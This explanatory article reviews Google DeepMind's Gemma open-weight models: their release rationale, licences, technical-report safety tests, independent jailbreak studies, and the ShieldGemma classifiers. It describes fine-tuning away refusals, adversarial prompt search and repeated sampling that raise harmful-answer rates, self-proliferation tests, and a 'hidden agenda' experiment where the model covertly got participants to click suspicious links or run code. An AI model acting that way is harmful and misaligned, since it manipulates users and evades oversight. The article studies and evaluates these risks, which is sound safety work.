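# Google DeepMind's Gemma open models: safety reports, ShieldGemma and the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit

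## What Gemma is and how Google justifies releasing it

Gemma is a family of language models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. It draws on the same research and technology as Gemini, Google's main commercial line of models. People use Gemini through Google's own products and servers, whereas Gemma is open-weight, meaning that people can download its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. By August 2026 the Gemma models had passed one billion downloads, according to *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026).

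### The generations and their documents

Google released the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024, according to its *Gemma releases* list. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, gives the dates for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. The current generation, Gemma 4, had four sizes when The Next Web covered its launch in *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), and now has five.

| Generation | First release | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Input | Technical report |
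|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21 February 2024 | 2, 7 | Text | March 2024 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 June 2024 | 2, 9, 27 | Text | August 2024 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | Text; images except in the smallest | March 2025 |
| Gemma 3n | 2025 | "Effective" 2 and 4 | Text, images, audio | None cited |
| Gemma 4 | 2 April 2026 | "Effective" 2.3 and 4.5; 12, 26, 31 | Text, images; audio in three sizes | July 2026 |

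"Effective" sizes leave out large lookup tables that add to a model's total parameters but need little computation.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Team describes the design, training and testing of each generation in a technical report. The four reports are *Gemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The exception is Gemma 3n, a generation for phones and other small devices, for which the Gemma 4 report cites only a web page. Google also publishes model cards, shorter standard documents on a model's intended uses, test results and limits. It issued one with the first generation and one with Gemma 4.

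Most sizes come in two versions. The pre-trained version is trained only on raw data, while the instruction-tuned version is trained further to follow requests and refuse harmful ones.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers, and users send their prompts there. The provider can therefore filter prompts and answers, close an abusive user's account, correct a fault, or withdraw the model. Google has none of these controls over a downloaded copy of Gemma. It can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one, and a person who runs Gemma at home can leave out any filter.

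In the first report, the Gemma Team attributed its emphasis on safety to "the irreversible nature of this release" and described two problems that follow from releasing the weights.

One risk is deliberate misuse. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, takes far less computation than the original training. Someone who wants a model to answer harmful requests can fine-tune it on such requests paired with compliant answers until it stops refusing. Google's terms of use prohibited this, but *Gemma* acknowledges that "we cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent" and says that stronger defences against intentional misuse need more research. The safety sections of the three later reports contain no similar admission, though they also describe no technical barrier that would prevent such fine-tuning.

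The other problem is that applications built by well-meaning developers may still produce toxic language, false statements or somebody's personal details. A provider of a hosted model can reduce these risks with filters, but the team noted that Gemma lacks "this layer of defense". Google therefore has to do what it can before release. In *Gemma 2*, the team concluded that downstream developers are also responsible for safety, and Google offers them a toolkit and the ShieldGemma classifiers.

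### Safety policies and training

Google's safety policies set out what its generative models should not produce. The reports for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 contain the same six items:

- child sexual abuse and exploitation
- personally identifiable information whose disclosure can lead to harm, such as Social Security numbers
- hate speech and harassment
- dangerous or malicious content, including the promotion of self-harm and instructions for harmful activities
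- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus.

The Gemma 4 list has five items, one fewer than the previous list. It keeps child sexual abuse, dangerous content and sexually explicit content, and now lists hate speech and harassment separately. It drops personal information and medical advice. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives no reason for dropping them.

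This matters for testing because a violation rate is the share of a model's answers to adversarial prompts that break the policy. If a model disclosed a private person's identity number or recommended a discredited treatment, either answer would be a violation under the older list. Under the Gemma 4 list, a tester could count them only as dangerous content. Google may still have rules on both subjects. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 model card introduces the same five items with "including", which leaves room for others, while the technical report uses "specifically". The team also still filters certain personal information out of the training data, but the safety section mentions no substitute for the rule on medical advice.

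Three training measures are meant to keep the models within the policies. The first report describes them in the most detail.

The team first filters the pre-training data. For Gemma 1, it used simple rules and classifier models to remove harmful or low-quality text, and automated tools to remove certain personal information. According to the Gemma 4 model card, Google DeepMind also screened for child sexual abuse material at several stages of data preparation. Of the three measures, only filtering affects the pre-trained versions, which Google also releases.

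Supervised fine-tuning comes next and trains the model to imitate good answers to sample prompts. The Gemma 1 team used a mix of human-written and machine-generated examples. It removed generated examples with unsafe or toxic answers but kept some that showed hedging and refusal, because these reduced false statements. To choose between data mixtures, the team had a larger model compare answers from a test model and a baseline, and some of the prompt sets were aimed specifically at safety.

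The last measure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. From these choices the team trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which the team used, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it rises as A's score increases relative to the other. The team then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, so the team used another capable model as an automatic rater to help guard against this. For Gemma 2, the team made the reward model about ten times as large as the model being trained. For Gemma 3, it combined several kinds of reward, including rewards for helpfulness, mathematics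 and code, while seeking to minimise harmfulness.

The reports for Gemma 2 and 3 list supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as safety measures. The safety section for Gemma 4 refers only to "train-time mitigations", though elsewhere the team describes its post-training as similar to Gemma 3's. Readers therefore have to infer from the earlier papers how Gemma 4 was trained to refuse requests. All of this training is limited because it acts on the model's weights, which users can change.

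### The case for release

Google needs a reason to release the models if it cannot recall them or prevent their misuse. The Gemma team gives one in the first report and repeats the main steps of the argument in the Gemma 2 and 3 reports.

Google's justification starts with the benefits of open models. They lower the cost of entry for new companies and independent developers, and they let safety researchers examine models directly, including pre-trained versions that hosted services rarely offer. In the later reports, the team cites examples such as Navarasa, a version of Gemma for 15 Indian languages.

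The team weighs this against malicious uses, such as deepfakes, disinformation and illegal material. It calls for caution because release is irreversible and the harms of open models "are not yet well defined". For more capable models, it mentions staggered releases or other forms of access as options.

Google's case for release depends on a comparison with what people can already get. Given the larger systems available, the team expected Gemma 1 to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". If the added risk is close to zero and the benefits are real, the benefits outweigh the risk. For Gemma 2, the team made the comparison with "larger and more powerful open models". This is a better test than the first report's comparison with "larger systems", which could include hosted ones. A hosted system may be more capable than Gemma, but its filters still hinder someone who wants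 to misuse it, so it is a poor substitute for a model without filters.

The reports for Gemma 2 and 3 also say that Google had received no reports of malicious use. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since a person who runs a model on a private computer sends nothing to Google.

### Does the argument hold?

Google's reasoning is sound for a single release decision. If people can already download an equally useful model for free, withholding Gemma protects nobody. The argument depends on the alternatives being equivalent, and the reports' figures leave that less certain than the word "negligible" suggests.

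The team uses scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. In the Gemma 2 report, Gemma 2 27B scored 1218, and the best open model in the ranking, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, scored 1262. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemma 3 27B scored 1338, which was 69 points above Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, scored 1363. Under the standard Elo formula, a 25-point lead means voters would prefer the leader about 54% of the time. Larger open models existed, as the team wrote, but most of those in the ranking did not score higher than Gemma 3.

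Google DeepMind designed Gemma to run on phones, laptops and single graphics cards. Gemma 4 31B fits in about 19 gigabytes when compressed. GLM 5.1, a Chinese open model with 744 billion parameters, would need about 370 gigabytes for its weights at four bits each. A well-funded attacker can rent the hardware to run GLM 5.1, but someone with one good computer cannot run it on that machine. That person's alternatives to Gemma are other small open models, and Gemma's selling point is that it outperforms them.

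Arena votes measure how much people like a model's answers, which is a poor guide to how much damage the model could help someone do. Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, are more relevant. The team ran such tests on Gemma 2 but compared it only with Google's own models. It did not test Google's claim that Gemma adds negligible risk beyond that of other developers' open models.

More generally, any developer can make this argument by pointing to the others. Suppose that two companies hold equally capable models. Once either has released its model, the other adds almost nothing by following. Yet if both had held back, the public would have neither model, so the two releases together made a difference that does not appear in either company's calculation. Small steps can also add up over time, since each release can go slightly beyond the last and then become part of the "existing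 ecosystem" that justifies the next. The argument gives a developer a reason to hold back only if its model would be the most capable open model. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, applied regardless of what others have released, would not have this weakness.

The safety section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that the team must continuously weigh openness against the risk of malicious use, that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, and that Google shares models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks. The section does not use the words "negligible" or "irreversible", and it no longer supports the claim about benefits and risks by comparing Gemma with larger open models. Google could still have made that comparison, since the report's Arena ranking of June 2026 places several much larger open models above Gemma 4 31B,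 with GLM 5.1 ahead by 24 points. The report does not explain whether the team lost confidence in the argument or simply wrote a shorter section.

### From Google's terms to the Apache licence

Until Gemma 4, Google released Gemma under a contract, the *Gemma Terms of Use*, that restricts how the models may be used. The terms incorporate Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which dates from February 2024 and covers, among other things, content related to child sexual abuse and the promotion of illegal activities. Anyone who redistributes Gemma or a model derived from it must impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. If a user breaks the agreement, Google may terminate it, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although the terms describe no way to do so on a private machine.

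Gemma 4 instead carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the work for any purpose if they keep certain notices. In its launch post, *Gemma 4*, Google presented the change as a response to feedback from developers. In a companion post on Google's open-source blog, *Gemma 4* (2026), Nia Castelly, amanda casari and Olivier Lacombe promise that developers can build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service".

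Whether the Prohibited Use Policy still binds a user now depends on the model and on how the user reaches it:

- **Earlier models that the terms list.** The policy still applies, including to models that people derive from them.
- **Gemma 4, downloaded.** The policy does not apply. The terms, which Google last changed on 1 April 2026, send Gemma 4 users to that model's own licence, and Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses. The model card's passage on misuse directs readers to guidelines and does not mention the policy. Ordinary law still applies.
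- **Gemma 4, through Google's servers.** Google's service terms apply, together with a use policy. A reply to Dawid_M, in *GEMMA API. Important question*, on Google's developer forum, draws this distinction between hosted access and downloaded weights. The policy in question appears to be Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers Google's AI services in general.

By dropping the old terms for Gemma 4, Google probably lost little practical power over anonymous wrongdoers, since the team had conceded in 2024 that the terms would not stop them. It lost more power over companies that host or resell modified versions. These companies can be identified, and under the old terms Google could have required them to pass on the restrictions or delete their copies.

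## The safety tests in the four technical reports

The Gemma team tested its models for harmful answers, copied training data and abilities that could enable severe harm. It published the most test results with Gemma 2, in August 2024, and fewer with each later generation, although the models became far more capable. The table lists the kinds of results in each report.

| Test | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
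|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety benchmarks | Scores | Scores | None | None |
| Policy violations | None | Words only | Words only | Words only |
| Memorisation | Rates | Rates | Rates | None |
| CBRN knowledge | None | "Low" | "Low" | None |
| Hacking, self-proliferation, persuasion | None | Scores | None | None |

### Harmful output

A public benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, so outsiders can run it on a downloaded model and check the developer's result. Google DeepMind published ten benchmark scores for Gemma 1.1, an update of the first generation, and nine for Gemma 2. In RealToxicity, the model continues pieces of web text and a classifier scores how toxic the continuations are. The average rose slightly, from 8.04 for Gemma 1.1 7B to 8.84 for Gemma 2 27B (lower is better). On ToxiGen, which concerns toxic statements about minority groups, the smallest model's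 score worsened from 29.64 to 48.32, while the larger models' scores barely changed. Most of the other benchmarks test for social bias, and several of those scores improved. On Winogender, which checks whether a model interprets pronouns according to stereotypes about occupations, accuracy rose from 57.64% for Gemma 1.1 7B to 77.22% for Gemma 2 27B.

Few of these prompts are requests for harmful help, so the scores are a poor measure of misuse risk. The safety sections of the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports contain no benchmark table.

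For *Gemma 2*, the team also asked human raters to compare the models' answers to safety prompts with those of GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. Gemma 2 27B won 49.6% of the comparisons, tied 10.8% and lost 39.6%. Gemma 1.1 7B had won 37.4% and lost 51.8%. This is an improvement, but the test only compares answers with each other, so a model can win even when both answers are harmful.

The violation-rate test is more direct. The team gave each model many machine-written adversarial prompts, and human raters judged whether the answers broke Google's safety policies. The team has never published the rate for Gemma or the number of prompts. It called Gemma 2's rate "significantly lower overall", especially on child safety, without naming the model it was comparing it with. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* calls the rate "significantly low overall". A developer deciding whether to add a filter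 needs to know whether the rate fell from 10% to 5% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and can't tell from either phrase.

For Gemma 4, the team reported "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, with few unjustified refusals. It ran the tests without safety filters, which is the right set-up for an open-weight model. The statement on violations covers text and image prompts for all five model sizes. Three of the sizes also accept audio, but the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* contains no safety results for spoken prompts. Google DeepMind's model card repeats the findings in nearly the same words and adds no figures.

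### Memorised training data

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can expose personal details or copyrighted text. To measure this for Gemma 1, the team sampled 10,000 documents from each body of training text. It gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document and compared the next 50 tokens the model produced with the original. The team counted a passage as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorised if the two versions differed by an edit distance of at most 10%, which allows for a few inserted, deleted or replaced tokens.

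Gemma 1 memorised text at a rate comparable to PaLM, an earlier Google model. Including near-copies raised the count by about half. The Gemma 2 report gives rates below 0.1%, with more copying from code, Wikipedia-style text and scientific sources than from other material. Gemma 3's rates were much lower still. Its 4B, 12B and 27B versions differed little, and the 1B version memorised less.

For Gemma 3, however, approximate memorisation was about 24 times as common as exact memorisation, so a test that counted only exact matches would have missed nearly all of the copied text. Total memorisation still fell, but such a test would have overstated the improvement.

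The team also ran the memorised passages through a Google tool that detects personal information. The tool ignores context and raises many false alarms, so the results probably overstate how much personal information the models memorised. It found no highly sensitive data for Gemma 1 or Gemma 2, and no personal information of any severity for Gemma 3. The team reported that 0.00026% of Gemma 2's memorised data, or about one case in 385,000, contained less sensitive personal information.

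The Gemma 4 report has no section on memorisation, although the team describes filtering the training data to reduce the risk. Outsiders can run public benchmarks on Gemma 4, but they cannot easily test for memorisation because the test requires a sample of the training data, which Google has not released.

### Gemma 2's dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm, regardless of how it usually behaves. The team ran a broad set of these evaluations on Gemma 2 27B, using methods that Google DeepMind researchers had published earlier in 2024, and reported the scores alongside those of Google's closed Gemini models.

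| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF hacking challenges solved | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Internal hacking challenges solved | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Hack the Box challenges solved | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Self-proliferation milestones reached | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
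| Expert help needed for all tasks (bits) | 12,462 | 13,026 | 11,046 |

**Hacking.** In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve secret information. Gemma 2 27B solved 45% of InterCode-CTF, the easiest of the three sets of challenges, compared with 16% for CodeGemma 7B, an earlier Gemma model for programming. Gemma 2 27B solved almost none of the challenges in the two harder sets. The team left out challenges that need internet access, so the scores are not comparable with other developers' scores.

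A separate test measured how well Gemma 2 27B could recognise security flaws in code. It performed close to chance on three datasets, with accuracies between 53% and 63%. On a fourth it reached 72%, similar to Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

**Self-proliferation** is the ability of an AI agent to copy itself to other machines and acquire the resources to keep running. The test's ten tasks included setting up an open language model on a cloud server. Gemma 2 27B completed none of them from start to finish, including the easiest, which was to install a Bitcoin wallet. To measure partial progress, Google DeepMind also split the tasks into 45 milestones and tested each separately, and the model completed 22.

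The last row of the table is an estimate of how much information, in bits, a human expert would have to supply for the model to finish every task. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Gemma 2 needed slightly less help than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but over 12,000 bits is still a great deal.

**Persuasion.** The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and ran four experiments:

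- *Charm offensive.* Participants chatted with the model as if catching up with an old friend. Afterwards, 80% agreed that they felt a personal connection and 75% that they would speak to it again. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the shares were 82% and 70%.
- *Hidden agenda.* Participants thought that they were talking to a chatbot for learning new things, while the model had secret instructions to make them do something. It got 34% to click a suspicious link, 9% to look up a researcher's email address and 11% to run obscure code in their browser.
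- *Money talks.* The model tried to make participants donate part of a £20 bonus to charity. Average donations did not differ significantly from those of people who had talked to no chatbot.
- *Web of lies.* The model argued for the right or the wrong answer to simple factual questions. It moved beliefs towards the right answer by 18% on average, about as much as human persuaders did. When it argued for the wrong answer, the effect was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 23% for humans.

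People liked talking to the model, but it was poor at deceiving them. Although 34% of participants clicked the link, the experiment cannot show how much the model's skill contributed. As the team noted, people trust the setting of a paid study, and the experiment had no comparison group that received a plain request to click.

All of these experiments used the instruction-tuned model. Someone with the weights could fine-tune Gemma 2 on hacking tasks, but the team described no test of a version trained this way. The scores therefore measure what the released model could do in Google's set-up and may underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

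**CBRN knowledge.** The team tested the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear hazards with its own multiple-choice questions, and of chemical hazards with a similar test by outside researchers. It concluded that this knowledge was "low" but did not define "low", give a score or compare the models with any other. Google has reasons to keep the questions secret, since they could point to dangerous information, but a percentage score would reveal little. Multiple-choice questions also test recall rather than the ability to guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

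### Gemma 3 and the stronger-model premise

The team cut this programme back to a "streamlined" set of tests for Gemma 3 and reserved detailed dangerous-capability assessments for models that might present a heightened risk. It argued that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model is often enough to cover less capable ones.

This can be valid as a claim about capability. Suppose a Gemini model scores below the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes dangerous. If Gemma is no better at hacking than that Gemini model, then Gemma is also below that level, and testing it separately would add little.

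The ceiling holds only if Gemma is weaker at the dangerous task itself, not just weaker overall, because the order of two models can change from one task to another. Gemma 2 27B was well behind Gemini 1.5 Pro on the hacking challenges, but it scored 72% to Gemini's 67% on one of the tests for security flaws. Gemma 3 27B scored 42.4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro's 59.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 89.0 to 86.5 on the MATH benchmark. The newer Gemini 2.0 Pro beat Gemma 3 27B on both, so a suitable ceiling may well have existed, but the team did not name the model it relied on.

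The argument also needs Gemini to score below the danger level. If Gemini scores above it, the result doesn't show whether Gemma does too. Google might still offer that Gemini model safely behind its own controls, but a downloaded copy of Gemma lacks those controls, so the argument can rely on Gemini's measured ability but not on the decision that Gemini was safe to deploy.

The public can fine-tune Gemma, so a Gemini test has to measure the most that anyone could get out of Gemini after fine-tuning. Otherwise, it will set too low a ceiling on what Gemma can do.

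The premise does not hold for safeguards. Whether a model refuses a harmful request depends on its own training, and a more capable model can refuse more or less often than a weaker one. A developer can learn how often its released model refuses only by testing that model. The Gemma team did this with Gemma 3, running the violation-rate test on the model itself.

Google DeepMind also made an exception for CBRN knowledge when testing Gemma 3, because the model had become better at science and mathematics. It used the same method as for Gemma 2 and again found the model's knowledge to be "low". The launch post, *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025), described the outcome as "a low risk level". That is a stronger conclusion than the technical report supports, because the questions measured knowledge, and the risk also depends on who uses the model and what other help they have.

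### Independent tests of the safeguards

Outside researchers have since measured how often Gemma models comply with harmful requests. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), Subhadip Mitra of Rota Labs compared one instruction-tuned model from each generation. Mitra first gave the models 400 unaltered harmful prompts from a public benchmark. A program then searched for more effective variations and kept the best of each type. Another language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

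| Model | Harmful answers to plain prompts | Harmful answers to the prompts kept by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.3% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.6% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 on both measures, although it was more capable. A test of a different model would miss this kind of change. Google's description of Gemma 3's violation rate as "significantly low" did not show the change either, because it did not compare the rate with Gemma 2's.

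The evidence suggests a decline but is not conclusive. Mitra ran the search three times per model, which is too few for statistical significance, though every run on Gemma 3 gave a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2. The judge was a small model with 8 billion parameters, and a larger model agreed with it on 34 of the 46 answers reviewed from those it had labelled harmful. The study also used a different model size for each generation, which may account for some of the differences.

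Gemma 4's lower rates support Google's claim that the model improved on Gemma 3, but the improvement was uneven. Among the prompts that the search kept in each category, the rate of harmful answers fell from 83% to 2% for cybercrime and to zero for chemical and biological topics, but was still 53% for misinformation. This need not contradict the claim of "minimal policy violations", because the Gemma 4 report's list of prohibited content does not include misinformation as such.

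A second study gives a somewhat higher figure for plain requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) sampled eight answers from Gemma 4 31B to each of 647 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks. The model complied at least once on 60 of the prompts (9.3%). Answers vary, so repeated attempts raise the chance of compliance. A model that complied with a request 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have about a 15% chance (1 − 0.98^8) of complying at least once in eight attempts. Someone running Gemma at home can ask as often as they like, with no provider monitoring the requests.

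Neither study reproduces Google's test, which used different prompts and human raters. Both show that testers can publish a violation rate, and that the rate depends heavily on how they count violations.

### Did Gemma 4 have the same evaluations as Gemini?

Gemma 4 31B scored 84.3 on GPQA Diamond, about twice Gemma 3 27B's 42.4. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, which can run on a phone, scored 43.4. On Terminal Bench Hard, in which a model carries out difficult tasks through a computer's command line, Gemma 3 27B scored 4 and Gemma 4 31B scored 36. Part of these gains may come from Gemma 4's thinking mode, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. Both tests measure general skills that dangerous knowledge and hacking depend on, though they don't test for either directly.

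In 2025, the team cited better performance in science and related subjects as its reason for testing Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge. Gemma 3 27B had scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Gemma 2 27B. The score rose by another 42 points with Gemma 4. By the team's reasoning, that gain also calls for a CBRN test, but the Gemma 4 report contains no CBRN result, and none for hacking, self-proliferation or persuasion.

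The team states that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". Taken literally, this would include the evaluations in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. The report also includes exploratory work on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Google's guidance for developers describes its assurance evaluations as covering both safety policies and dangerous capabilities. If Gemma 4 went through all of these evaluations, Google has not published the results.

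A narrower reading is more likely, in which the "same" evaluations are only the content-safety tests and a Gemini model again stands in for Gemma on dangerous capabilities. Later in the same section, the team writes that it balances "development speed with targeted safety testing" while upholding its Frontier Safety Framework. The wording is almost unchanged from the Gemma 3 report, where it followed the explanation of why the team had run fewer tests. Every result in the Gemma 4 safety section also concerns harmful content. In the April 2026 launch post for Gemma 4, Google made a different claim, that the models undergo the same "infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary ones. Such protocols protect the systems on which a company builds and stores its models, and do not affect what a model will do for its user.

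The Gemma 4 report refers to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* but does not state how close the model came to any of the Framework's critical capability levels. These are the points at which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm without adequate safeguards, in areas including CBRN and cyber attacks. If the team relied on a stronger Gemini model instead, readers would need to know which one, and whether it stayed below those levels on ability alone, without safeguards that Gemma lacks.

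## The Responsible Generative AI Toolkit and the ShieldGemma classifiers

Google trains Gemma and tests it before release, but it cannot know what each developer will build with it. A detailed answer about drug doses may be right in an application for nurses and dangerous in one for teenagers. Google therefore leaves each developer to decide what their application should allow and to add safeguards that enforce that decision.

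Google explained this approach on Gemma's launch day in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024). Google said it held Gemma to a higher bar than its proprietary models when assessing the risk of abuse, because fewer protections exist for open models. It also gave developers the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, in which Peran, Meier-Hellstern and colleagues ask them to consider problems with both the model and the application. The toolkit can reduce accidental harm but does little to prevent deliberate misuse, since anyone can leave the safeguards out.

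### What the toolkit contains

Google's *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit* is a website that combines written guidance with software. In September 2025 it had these main parts:

| Stage | Part | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Guidance on policies | Deciding what an application should not produce |
| Alignment | Guidance on tuning | Training a model to follow those policies |
| Alignment | Model Alignment | Rewriting prompts in response to criticism |
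| Alignment | Learning Interpretability Tool | Finding out which parts of a prompt affect the answer |
| Evaluation | LLM Comparator | Comparing two sets of answers side by side |
| Safeguards | ShieldGemma | Checking text and images against a policy |
| Safeguards | Agile classifiers | Building a classifier for a custom policy |
| Safeguards | SynthID Text | Watermarking generated text |
| Safeguards | Three hosted services | Checking content on Google's servers |

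The guidance on policies comes first because the other tools need a policy to enforce. Model Alignment changes the prompt, not the model's weights. The developer describes what is wrong with the answers, and a language model such as Gemini uses the criticism to write a better prompt. The developer can then use LLM Comparator to see how the answers have changed. In *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, Mullins (2024) announced Model Alignment and SynthID Text and said that the new tools would work with any language model.

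SynthID Text slightly adjusts the probabilities of words as a model writes, which leaves a watermark that a detector can find later. The Decoder reported that the watermark works on as few as three sentences but has weaknesses when someone edits the text. The developer has to apply it during generation, so a person who runs Gemma privately can leave it off. A company can therefore use the watermark to identify its own output, but not all text that Gemma has written.

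Agile classifiers are for developers whose rules differ from Google's. A bank, for example, might want to block investment advice. The developer labels some examples and fine-tunes Gemma on them with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Google's *Agile Classifiers* reports an F1 score of 0.80 on ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, with 200 training examples, and 0.84 with 800. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

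The hosted services are a text moderation service in Google Cloud, Checks AI Safety, and Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Developers who use them depend on Google to keep them running. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it will close the service after 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another one. Developers can download ShieldGemma and run it themselves, so they do not depend on Google to keep it running.

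### How Google trained ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma is a set of safety classifiers with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An application can use them to check a user's prompt before Gemma answers and to check the answer before the user sees it. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Zeng, Liu, Mullins and colleagues describe training them on six types of harm: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity.

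The team relied mainly on machine-written examples, because real conversations contain few harmful messages and raise privacy concerns. It asked a language model for prompts that combined a harm type with a topic, a use and a place. For example, combining hate speech, chefs, a report and the UK produced a request for a report on how bossy and hot-headed head chefs are. The team generated 50,000 prompts and 50,000 pairs of prompts and answers this way, then added 20,000 examples that were more varied or difficult and 14,000 from a public dataset by Anthropic.

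Labelling all 134,000 examples by hand would have taken a lot of work, so the team selected 15,000. It grouped similar texts and drew from each group in turn to reduce near-duplicates. It favoured texts to which the first Gemma model assigned a probability of violation close to 0.5. It also kept 10% of the texts with high-confidence predictions, in case those predictions were wrong.

Three people then rated each example, and the majority decided the label. The raters could judge a text harmless even if a model had written it to be hateful. The team used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing.

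A classifier can wrongly learn that words such as "Muslim" or "gay" are themselves signs of harm. To counter this in ShieldGemma, the team used a language model to make copies of training examples with the identity changed, for example from one ethnicity to another. People removed faulty copies, and each remaining copy kept the original's label. The team acknowledged that changing the identity in a text may still change ShieldGemma's classification.

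Finally, the team fine-tuned the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. Each training prompt contained the text to check, one written policy and the question of whether the text violated that policy. The model had to begin its answer with Yes or No. Because each request covers one policy, a developer who checks both user prompts and model responses for four types of harm must run the classifier eight times per exchange.

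### From a score to a decision

Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible word. ShieldGemma's score uses the probabilities of Yes and No:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of a word's probability, so when T = 1 the formula uses the probability itself. Suppose Yes has a probability of 0.3 and No has 0.6, with the remaining 0.1 going to other words. If T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33. If α = 0.1, it is 0.4 / 1.1 = 0.36. Raising either α or T pulls the score towards 0.5, and the effect of α is strongest when the model gives little probability to either word. The team used T = 1 and α = 0 for its published results.

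The developer chooses a threshold, and the application blocks any text that scores at or above it. A text scoring 0.33 would pass at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.3. The table gives invented results for 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful messages blocked | Harmful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% | 90% | 0.64 |
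| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% | 50% | 0.65 |

Precision is the share of blocked messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the application blocks. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is highest here at a threshold of 0.5, but that may not be the best threshold for every application. The developer of a children's application might accept 90 wrongly blocked messages to catch 90 harmful ones, while the developer of a tool for crime novelists might not. Google warns in the toolkit that over-filtering can cause harm too. The ShieldGemma team says its models may be overly conservative and recommends that developers adjust the threshold.

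AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures a classifier's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, and one that gives random scores has an area roughly equal to the share of harmful examples in the data.

### Results for the text classifiers

Google bases its main claims about ShieldGemma on two outside datasets. OpenAI Moderation contains 1,680 texts from the web, and ToxicChat contains 10,000 prompts from conversations with chatbots.

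| Classifier | OpenAI Moderation: F1 | OpenAI Moderation: AU-PRC | ToxicChat: F1 | ToxicChat: AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.887 | 0.704 | 0.778 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.907 | 0.694 | 0.782 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.886 | 0.729 | 0.811 |
| LlamaGuard1 7B | 0.758 | 0.847 | 0.616 | 0.626 |
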